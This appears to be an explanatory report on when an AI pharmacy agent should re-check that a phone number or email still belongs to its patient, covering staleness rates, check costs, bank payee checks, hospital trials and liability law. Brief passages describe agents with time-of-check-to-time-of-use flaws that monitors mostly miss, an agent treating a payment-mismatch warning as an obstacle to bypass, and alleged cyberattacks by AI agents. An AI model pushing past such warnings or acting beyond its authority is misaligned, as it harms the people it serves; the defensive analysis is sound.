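The pharmacy confirmed Ruth Dolan's phone number in March 2023. Asking her to prove who she is before every text would make her switch pharmacies, but if the pharmacy never asks again, it will eventually text a stranger. How long it can reasonably wait before checking again depends on how often phone numbers pass to new owners, how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a check causes.

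### How quickly a phone number goes stale

Suppose people give up their numbers at a steady rate r per year, and are no more likely to give up an old number than a new one. The chance that a binding has gone stale after t years is then:

p(t) = 1 − exp(−rt)

The older US figures, about 35 million disconnections a year among some 860 million numbers, give a rate of about 0.041 a year. At that rate, 4% of numbers are disconnected within one year, about 11.5% within three years, and about a third within ten years.

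Fewer of these numbers have a new holder, because an old number typically goes unused for three or four months before somebody else gets it. If that gap is three and a half months, about 10.4% of numbers will have passed to someone else after three years, and fewer if some sit idle for longer. If a reminder goes to a disconnected number, Dolan misses it, but no stranger learns about her epilepsy.

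The rate is uncertain. The official count for the end of 2024 implies at least 0.07 a year, or 19% after three years, but it includes numbers that robocallers used and threw away. In the Which? survey, one in ten members had changed their mobile number in a decade, which implies a lower rate of about 0.011 a year, or 3% after three years.

Even a correct average rate would be wrong for most patients. Suppose half never change their number and the other half do so at a rate of 0.082 a year, which keeps the average at 0.041. About 69% of the numbers still right after ten years would then belong to people who never change, so a number that has lasted that long is safer than the formula implies. The pharmacy would do better to estimate r from its own records, separately for groups such as prepaid customers, by counting how many old numbers turn out to be wrong when it checks them.

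### When a check is worth its cost

Call the harm from acting for the wrong person H, the share of stale bindings that a check catches c, and the cost of the check k. A check prevents an average loss of p(t) × H × c, so it is worth making when:

p(t) × H × c > k

The table works this out for a perfect check (c = 1) that costs 5 cents, with r at 0.041. The harms are invented.

| Harm if the agent has the wrong person | Chance of staleness that justifies a check | Age of the binding at that point |
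|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | About 15 months |
| $20 | 0.25% | About 3 weeks |
| $500 | 0.01% | About a day |

The check is never worth making if an error would do less than 5 cents of harm. If the check catches only half of the errors, the agent can wait about twice as long before checking again, because each check is worth half as much.

The value of c is easy to get wrong. A texted code costs almost nothing to send, but if Dolan's number has been reassigned, the man who now has it will return the code correctly. In that case c is close to zero, and the code isn't worth sending however little it costs.

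The one-day figure also needs adjusting for US phone numbers. It counts disconnections, and nobody else should receive a disconnected number for 45 days. If the pharmacy worries only about strangers who get the number from the phone company, it can skip the check for 45 days after Dolan last confirmed the number, then check before any $500 action. This grace period doesn't apply if she gives her phone to her son.

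The rule makes two simplifications that both understate the value of checking. It considers one action at a time, although a check also protects the agent's later actions. It also assumes that strangers make the same requests as patients. Suppose one binding in a thousand is stale, and a stranger is 20 times as likely as a patient to ask for a new delivery address. About 2% of the people who ask for one are then strangers, so the request itself is a reason to check.

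### The cost of turning Dolan away

Checks also stop the right people. Let f be the share of genuine patients whom a check wrongly rejects and L the cost of each rejection. The condition becomes:

p(t) × H × c > k + (1 − p(t)) × f × L

If the check rejects 1% of genuine patients and each rejection costs $10 in time and annoyance, these rejections add about 10 cents to the 5-cent price of each check. The agent should then wait nearly three days before checking again when the possible harm is $500, and over three and a half years when it is $1.

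But Dolan takes a drug for epilepsy, and a rejection that leaves her without tablets could cost far more than $10. If a rejection costs $1,000, the same 1% error rate adds about $10 to the cost of every check, and the risk of a $500 harm wouldn't justify another check for about six months.

That result is a reason to make rejection less harmful. If Dolan fails the check, the pharmacy can keep sending her tablets to the address it already has and refuse only the change of address. An impostor gains nothing from that, and Dolan still gets her medicine unless she has moved. Because a wrongful rejection then does less harm, the pharmacy can check much more often.

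### Checks that go out of date before the agent acts

The pharmacy's agent might check Dolan's number in the morning and text her prescription in the evening. Programmers call this gap time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks that something is true, then acts on it after it has changed.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in language-model agents. It used 66 tasks, each needing at least two tool calls, from a simulated set of banking, travel, chat and office tools. In 56 of the tasks, an early step read something, such as a calendar, and a later step depended on it not having changed.

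They then tried three defences with GPT-4o, a model that is now old:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans cut the number of tasks with such plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two tools into one, so that the check and the action ran together, cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

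With all three in place, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of about three tasks out of 66. Fusing the tools looks the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on the model making a better plan.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only two papers on this problem. The second found the same gap in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

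These gaps last seconds, but years separate Dolan's confirmation in 2023 from a text today. Combining the two steps would still help the pharmacy. If the tool that sends a prescription message looks up the number itself just before sending, the agent can't rely on an earlier check, even one from that morning.

Banks leave a longer gap between checking and acting. DZ Bank's *Entscheidungshilfe Zahlungsausgang*, a guide for business customers, explains that the bank compares the recipient's name with the account when the customer submits a scheduled transfer, not when it carries the transfer out. If a customer orders a payment in March for June, the bank checks the name in March.

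### How computers tell a reused slot from the original

Computers reuse identifiers too. A file server keeps each file in a numbered slot, and when somebody deletes the file, the server reuses the slot for a new file. A program that still had the old slot number could then open the wrong file. Many file servers prevent this with a generation number, which goes up each time they reuse the slot. If a program requests slot 812, generation 3, and the slot is now on generation 4, the server returns an error.

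Phone numbers have no generation number to show that they have been reassigned. The man across town has the same ten digits that Dolan had, and nothing in his texts shows that someone else had the number before him.

A login account's subject identifier serves this purpose, so a careful service could have used it to tell Priya from the buyer who recreated her address.

The pharmacy can check a list of disconnections to see whether Dolan's phone number has been disconnected since she last confirmed it on 14 March 2023, and so may now belong to someone else. For a domain, it can check the creation date in the public registration records. If Dolan's studio domain was created after the day she confirmed her email address, the domain must have lapsed and been registered again. A domain sold before it lapses keeps its old creation date, so an unchanged date doesn't prove that she still owns it.

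### Asking each time or waiting to be told

An expiry date is the simplest way to force a new check, and it needs no help from phone companies. If the pharmacy lets every phone binding expire after 90 days, only about 1% will have gone stale by then at the US rate. But the pharmacy would have to ask every patient to confirm four times a year, and each time about 99 in 100 would have nothing to report.

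The pharmacy can look the number up in a list of disconnected numbers, like the one in the US, without disturbing Dolan. It can do this just before it acts, as long as somebody keeps such a list up to date.

Third, whoever controls the identifier can announce that it has changed hands. *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025) defines standard messages for this, which belong to the Shared Signals family. An "identifier recycled" message reports that the identifier now belongs to someone new. An "identifier changed" message reports that a user has moved from an old address or number to a new one. Only the provider in charge of the identifier should send an "identifier changed" message, so Dolan's email company may announce her new address, but a shop where she logs in with it should not. Another message reports that somebody has started account recovery.

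A weakness of the "recycled" message is that the sender need not say when the number changed hands. Suppose the man across town gets Dolan's number in September and registers with the pharmacy in October. If the message arrives in November, the pharmacy might conclude that his registration is the outdated one and cut him off.

Users should also be able to opt out of these messages. Scurtescu and colleagues add a delay before the opt-out takes effect, mainly so that a thief who has just taken over an account can't switch the messages off at once.

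If the pharmacy received prompt notice of even half of all handovers, the rate of undetected ones would halve and it could wait twice as long between checks. But it can't assume that no notice means no handover, because it can't tell a phone company that doesn't send notices from one that has no handovers to report.

There is little public sign so far that phone companies send "recycled" messages, so for now the pharmacy would have to keep asking. The OpenID Foundation has approved the final specification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*. Google already sends related messages, but the specification says they use an outdated field name, so receivers have to write extra code. Login.gov, the US government's login service, supports only some of the message types, according to its developer page *Security Events*.

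### Do identity checks prevent mistakes?

The best experiments come from hospitals, where doctors sometimes order drugs and tests in the wrong patient's electronic record. They choose the right patient more than 99.9% of the time, according to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*. But they place so many orders that they still make roughly 600,000 of these errors a year in the United States.

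*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, a January 2026 case report, describes a grave error of this kind. A patient's heart had stopped, and staff let the patient die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained a do-not-resuscitate order.

To count wrong-patient orders, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) searched for cases in which a doctor placed an order for one patient, quickly withdrew it, and placed it again for another. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, they report that about three-quarters of these cases were real errors.

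They then randomly assigned doctors and other staff to three groups. One group worked as usual, another saw a prompt with the patient's identity and had to confirm it, and the third had to re-enter identifying details before ordering. The prompt reduced the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16%, and re-entry by 40%. Re-entry probably works better because nobody can do it by reflex, although it takes longer.

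The measure detects only errors that somebody noticed and corrected within minutes. The trial therefore doesn't show how many unnoticed errors the checks prevented, and those are the most likely to hurt a patient.

A 2019 randomised trial tested a different precaution, limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time. This didn't reduce the share of orders placed for the wrong patient compared with allowing four open records. But clinicians who were allowed four mostly had only one open when they placed an order, so the two groups differed less than intended, and a real benefit might have gone undetected.

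Hospitals can also make the right patient easier to recognise without interrupting anyone. The study of photographs covered 2.56 million orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the patient's picture appeared at the top of the record. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of an error with photographs in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so patients with a picture may have differed from the rest in other ways.

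Newborns used to be particularly hard to identify because many shared a placeholder name. In one case a doctor mistook a baby listed as "MC Jane Doe" for his mother and ordered psychiatric drugs for him. US hospitals have had to give newborns more distinctive names since January 2019, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

These results apply only partly to the pharmacy's agent. A doctor with the wrong record open usually knows which patient they mean, so a moment's attention is enough to correct the mistake. The agent doesn't have that knowledge, so if it is prompted to confirm the patient while answering the man who now has Dolan's old number, it will read "Ruth Dolan" from the file linked to that number and confirm. To be useful, the agent's check has to use something other than the binding in doubt, such as the list of disconnections or Dolan's passkey.

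### What happened when banks began checking names

Banks have run such a check on a huge scale. A customer who pays by transfer enters a name and an account number, and until recently many banks used only the number. Now the sender's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name and number match before sending the money. The check concerns the payee, not the principal, but like the pharmacy, the bank asks whether a number leads to the intended person.

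The British version, Confirmation of Payee, covers more than 99% of transfers on the country's main fast-payment system and handles over two million checks a day, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on*, whose writer helped build the service, reports that claims for money sent to the wrong account have fallen by 59% as a share of transfers since the launch. *Confirmation of Payee*, an earlier account from the service's operator, Pay.UK, put the fall at 53%.

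This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, but the specific error that the check is meant to catch fell by more than half, which is hard to attribute to chance.

The evidence on fraud is weaker. Finextra's article also reports that losses from some types of fraud fell by 20% to 40%, but other policies changed over the same years. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* found that these losses fell by about 21% after one such change, an October 2024 rule that makes banks reimburse scam victims. In *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the Payment Systems Regulator itself claimed only "some evidence" that name checks had slowed the growth of certain scams.

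A name check does little against a fraudster who talks the victim into paying. In France, losses from such frauds rose by 34% in 2025 to €516 million, according to Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026). In the most common type, a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank. The French figure isn't a fair test of name checks, because they became compulsory across the euro area only on 9 October that year.

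By April 2026, 2,768 payment companies had joined the European scheme, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). In Latvia, the central bank's service handled 57.4 million checks in its first five months. In a survey reported in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, 68% of respondents had noticed the new check, and half of those said it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. That would be about a third of the population in less than half a year, which seems too many. Some of them had probably been warned about an account that was the right one.

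### Warnings that people learn to ignore

False alarms are common in these schemes. ABBL's *Verification of Payee* reports that in Luxembourg, 60% of checks produce a full match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while the remaining 7% can't be completed. Suppose that one transfer in a thousand is going to the wrong account, which is a high estimate. Even if the check catches every one of them, at most one "no match" warning in 140 will be genuine.

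Most of the other warnings have ordinary explanations. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists companies that trade under several names, payment systems that cut long names short, and accounts that collect money for someone else. Germany's consumer federation complains in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Empfängerüberprüfung beim Banking* that a missing middle name or a misplaced hyphen can be enough to trigger a warning. Among people in Germany who had seen a warning in the past six months, 58% got one on about one in four transfers or more. Some said they now ignored them.

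The warnings had also caught real errors, including outdated bank details, which are the same kind of stale binding that worries the pharmacy. Of German online-banking users, 91% approved of the check in principle, although 27% thought banks had implemented it badly.

Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit payments in bulk. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* reports that between October 2025 and January 2026, customers declined it for 76% to 84% of their files of standard transfers. A company that pays the same suppliers every month may reasonably see little risk in opting out, but it will also skip the check in the month a supplier's details change.

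In the cost rule, a warning that people click past has a low c, and every false alarm lowers it further. If an agent asked Dolan to approve a login prompt before each reminder, she would learn to approve prompts without reading them, including one that a thief had triggered. So the pharmacy should make its frequent checks silently, by looking up her number and the date on her domain, and interrupt her only when a look-up finds something or the request is risky.

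An agent instructed to complete a bill payment may treat a "close match" warning as an obstacle to get past. The payment tool should therefore stop automatically at a mismatch, regardless of the model's assessment.

### What a check gives away

A check can reveal a private link, such as the one between an account number and its owner's name, to whoever triggers it. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that, under the European payment rules, a payer who enters a close match for the name on an account is shown the actual name. This helps someone who has misspelt a friend's name, but it also helps someone who has an account number and wants to know whose it is. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported, in an item collected under *Schlagwort*, that banks in many cases disclose the customer's full name, affecting millions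 of people.

The pharmacy has the same problem whenever it asks a question. "Is this still Ruth Dolan's number?" reveals to the man who now has the number that it used to be hers and where she gets her prescriptions, even though it names no medicine. If the text came from a fertility clinic or an HIV service, the sender's name alone would reveal too much about her health.

Notices can also leak private information. The "identifier changed" message may include the new address, and a woman who changed her address to get away from a violent partner wouldn't want the new one sent to every company that knew the old one, especially the company where he works. Scurtescu and colleagues make the field for the new address optional, and a careful provider would leave it empty unless she had agreed to share it.

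The number's current holder learns nothing from a look-up, which is another reason to begin with one. If it shows a disconnection since March 2023, the agent can stop texting the number without revealing anything. If someone then texts from that number, the agent can reply with the same log-in request it sends to every unknown number.

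## Who is answerable when an agent acts for the wrong person?

If the pharmacy's agent tells the man across town which drug Ruth Dolan takes, the pharmacy is answerable. The software can't be, because under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, only a person or organisation that can hold rights and owe duties can be a principal or an agent, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that a legal agent can face penalties for misbehaving. A human assistant who spends $150 on a courier after being told to spend at most $100 may owe the extra $50, but a program can't be made to repay it.

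In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*).

People who use agents of their own are in a similar position. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to make a contract for its user without human review. If Dolan's own assistant orders a kiln, she can't escape the contract just by saying she never saw the order. The company that supplies the assistant may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US judge allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants, rather than the software itself, had acted as the employer's agent.

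### Authority that Dolan never gave

Agency law also helps decide whether a stranger's request binds Dolan. People acting for her have actual authority only if they reasonably believe, from what she has said or done, that she wants them to act. When the man asks the pharmacy to send her tablets to his address, it may honestly think it is following her wishes, but she has not expressed any.

Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone is acting for a principal, as long as that belief can be traced to the principal. Suppose Dolan tells the pharmacy that her daughter handles her prescriptions, and later tells only her daughter to stop. The pharmacy can keep relying on Dolan's statement until it has reason to doubt that statement. It can't rely on the man's texts in the same way, because they came from him rather than from Dolan.

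The pharmacy might reply that Dolan gave it the number and never withdrew it. Under a related doctrine, estoppel, people can be liable for someone else's mistaken belief if they carelessly caused it, or knew about it and failed to correct it. This argument might succeed against a customer who ignored repeated requests to update her details, but it looks weak against one who forgot that the pharmacy had her old number.

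Anyone who claims to act for somebody else guarantees that they have the authority to do so. If they lack it, they may have to compensate whoever relied on the claim, even if they made it honestly. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), an English court made solicitors pay the other side's costs because they had kept defending a client after he lost his mental capacity, even though they didn't know he had. Dolan could face a similar claim if her agent keeps ordering clay on the supplier account that she sold with her studio. The software can't give a guarantee, so the supplier would seek compensation from her.

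### When the principal dies, loses capacity or changes their mind

Under the older common law, an agent's authority ended as soon as the principal died, even if the agent had no way of knowing. Under the *Restatement*, it ends when the agent has notice of the death. If the principal loses mental capacity, authority ends once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it. The principal can prevent this by signing a durable power of attorney, which stays in force after the loss. A principal can also revoke authority at any time, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Apparent authority may last longer, until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

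A business may have legal notice of a fact that nobody has entered into its AI agent's system. If Dolan's daughter tells a pharmacist that her mother has died, the law will generally treat the pharmacy as knowing. But unless somebody updates the system, the agent's refresh token at the insurer will keep working, and the agent may continue to check Dolan's cover every month.

### Who can consent to calls on a reassigned number?

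US courts have heard many cases about out-of-date phone numbers under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). The TCPA bans most automated calls to mobile phones unless the caller has the "prior express consent of the called party". The recipient can claim $500 for each unlawful call, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully.

In *Soppet v. Enhanced Recovery Company* (2012), Chief Judge Easterbrook gave the first appeals court ruling on whose consent counts after a phone number changes hands. Two customers had given AT&T their mobile numbers and later owed it money. At least three years after they gave the numbers, a debt collector's machine began calling those numbers, which by then belonged to Teresa Soppet and Loidy Tang. It called one number 18 times and the other 29 times.

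The collector argued that the "called party" was the customer it meant to reach. Easterbrook found the phrase seven times in the relevant section. Four uses clearly meant the current subscriber, one meant whoever answered, and the two about consent were unclear. He read those two as meaning the current subscriber as well, so a customer's consent lapses when the number goes to someone else. Similarly, he reasoned, if a borrower lets a bank enter his garage to repossess his car and then sells the house, the bank can't enter the new owner's garage.

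The collector admitted that it would have had no defence if a customer had written the number down wrongly, and Easterbrook saw no reason to treat a reassigned number differently. By this reasoning, the pharmacy would be in the same legal position whether the clerk made a typing error or Dolan's number was out of date.

The collector also warned that the ruling would make debt collection more expensive and raise prices for everyone. Easterbrook said that was a matter for Congress and suggested ways to comply. For example, a person could make the first call, or the collector could ask the creditor whether the number was still right and get the creditor to cover the cost of any mistake.

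Gilman (2014), in *Osorio v. State Farm Bank*, followed the same reading in a case where the number had not been reassigned. Clara Betancourt had given State Farm the mobile number of her housemate, Fredy Osorio. She said it was only for emergencies, while State Farm said she had listed it as her work number. After she missed a credit card payment, a collector made 327 automated calls to Osorio's number in about six months. At $500 each, the calls could cost State Farm $163,500.

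State Farm argued that Betancourt could consent for Osorio because they shared a home, an adult son and a phone plan. Gilman held that only the subscriber or an authorised agent could consent, and that living together doesn't automatically make one adult another's agent. Under Florida law, Betancourt could have had apparent authority only if Osorio himself had represented her as his agent. The court left it to a jury to decide whether she was in fact his agent, and whether he had withdrawn any consent by telling the callers to stop, as he said he had.

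The lower court had also ordered Betancourt to pay State Farm about $132,000 in legal fees for giving it the wrong number, but the appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, reversed that order. Later in 2014, the same court applied the *Osorio* reading to Wells Fargo, which had relied on the consent of a former customer who used to have the number.

### From one free call to a database check

These rulings could be expensive for a large business. Suppose the pharmacy has a million patients and last confirmed their numbers three years ago. At the older US rate, about 104,000 of those numbers would now belong to someone else. One automated voice call to each number could bring claims of about $52 million, unless an exemption applied.

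In 2015 the FCC excused callers for the first call they made after a number was reassigned. From the second call on, it treated them as knowing about the change, even if nobody had answered the first. In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), a federal appeals court struck down this rule. The FCC had said callers could reasonably rely on the previous subscriber's consent, but it hadn't explained why a single unanswered call made that unreasonable.

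The FCC's replacement depends on the Reassigned Numbers Database, which shows whether a phone company has disconnected a number since a given date. As set out in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the rule in July 2026 excused a caller who could prove the following:

1. The caller had obtained valid consent from the person who then held the number.
2. The caller checked the latest data in the database, which answered "no", meaning that nobody had disconnected the number since the date of that consent.
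3. The answer was wrong, and the caller made the call because of it.

This rule doesn't protect callers who never checked or who got the answer "no data". The FCC also refused to protect callers who relied on commercial databases, because those databases covered fewer people and the FCC couldn't judge their quality. According to the National Law Review, a business may have a contractor run the query, but the business itself must be able to prove that the query was run.

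The protection also depends on which date is entered. The FCC's explanation of the rule allows a date later than that of the customer's consent, but the rule itself mentions only the date of consent. If the pharmacy entered a date after the man got Dolan's number, it would have no protection, because the resulting "no" would be correct.

### Do these rules cover AI calls and texts?

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) applies robocall rules to AI voice calls. It classes AI-generated voices as "artificial", so callers need consent to use them. According to the law firm Troutman (2024), the ruling makes no exception for technology that claims to be equivalent to a live person, so an agent that can hold a conversation is not exempt. The database protection also applies to these calls.

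That ruling is now less secure. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* explains that in June 2025 the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that trial courts may reject the FCC's interpretation of the statute. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions, on the same day, about whether a text message counts as a call under part of the law (Troutman, 2025). Someone could now also ask a court to disregard the database protection, because the FCC, not Congress, created it.

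The ban on automated calls may not require consent for the pharmacy's texts, even if a text counts as a call. The texts contain no artificial voice, so the ban covers them only if the pharmacy uses an autodialler. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, so an agent that texts numbers from a patient file probably isn't an autodialler. The pharmacy could therefore owe the man $500 for a recorded message that says only "your order is ready" but owe nothing under this ban for a text that names Dolan's drug.

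### What the pharmacy owes the patient

The TCPA protects the person who gets the unwanted call, so Dolan has to rely on privacy law, which in US healthcare mainly means the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and its regulations. Before giving out health information, a pharmacy must generally verify the identity and authority of anyone it doesn't already know. If it tells the man about Dolan's drug, the disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the pharmacy can show a low probability that the information was compromised. That would be hard to show if he has read the text and replied.

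The pharmacy must then notify Dolan without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The 60 days start when the pharmacy would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence, even if it found out later. Notice normally goes by first-class post to the patient's last known address. If the agent has let the man change the address in Dolan's file, the letter may go to him instead of Dolan.

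HIPAA doesn't let patients sue for damages, although state law sometimes does. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to compensation. It also requires businesses to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, so keeping the outdated number could itself be a violation. A business that sends personal data to the wrong person must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the mistake, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the business must also tell the person affected. A company that runs the agent on the pharmacy's behalf must alert the pharmacy, which usually has to send these notices.

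In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that an organisation's security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its security was adequate. The FCC similarly requires the caller to show that it checked. One difference is that a good security record doesn't excuse a European pharmacy from notifying people when it's required to.

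### New proposals and lawsuits

Recent writing about liability for agents is mostly about how to trace an agent's action to somebody who can answer for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes "A-corps", companies run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. Each company would have a digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

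Blycha and colleagues would instead put agents on an independent register linking each one to a legally responsible person. Software would check an agent's legal authority each time it acted, and could withdraw that authority. They argue that existing protocols can show an agent had technical permission, but not whether someone validly granted its legal authority.

Either proposal would help if nobody knew who ran the agent that ordered the clay, but they would do little for Dolan, who already knows which pharmacy texted the stranger.

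Blycha and colleagues also argue that a business can't excuse itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable. Courts usually ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the business could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Phone companies have openly reissued numbers for decades, so a pharmacy would struggle to argue that a text reaching a stranger was unforeseeable.

The cited lawsuits involve other kinds of failure. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks by its agents, claiming the company had tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. The outcome may affect how much care developers owe the public, but the case doesn't concern an agent that mistook one customer for another.

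### Would the database protection suit agents in general?

The phone rule could be a model for other mistakes about a principal. A business would escape liability only if it had recently checked a reliable source and the source was wrong. This would give it a strong reason to check, which is why the FCC expected the protection to reduce unwanted calls. The business would also have a reason to record when it last confirmed each customer's details, because it couldn't prove its defence without that date. And a careful business wouldn't be liable for an error it had no practical way to find. The FCC argued that without the protection, callers would have the impossible task of spotting mistakes in an otherwise complete database.

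But few identifiers have such a source. No public register shows whether a mail provider has given Dolan's old address to somebody else, or which of two Ruth Dolans is texting. If the law accepted any reasonable check instead, businesses would argue that a texted code was enough, even though the man would return it correctly. A regulator would have to decide which checks count for each kind of identifier, and update the list as checks became outdated.

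A business might also treat a clean result as permission to ignore other evidence. Suppose the database wrongly shows no disconnection, and the man then texts "Who's Ruth?" Under the phone rule, the pharmacy would find it hard to show that any later call resulted from the database's error. A rule for agents should explicitly end the protection once the business has reason to doubt the customer's identity.

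Under the phone rule, the stranger also has no claim against a caller who checked, and the phone company that failed to report the disconnection doesn't have to pay instead. That may be tolerable when the harm is an annoying call. It is much harder to defend when an agent has revealed Dolan's epilepsy or sent her tablets to another house, since she was even less likely than the pharmacy to find the error in the database. In those cases, a pharmacy that checked properly should not be penalized, but it should still have to tell her, correct her file and pay for the harm. It could then try to recover the money from the phone company.
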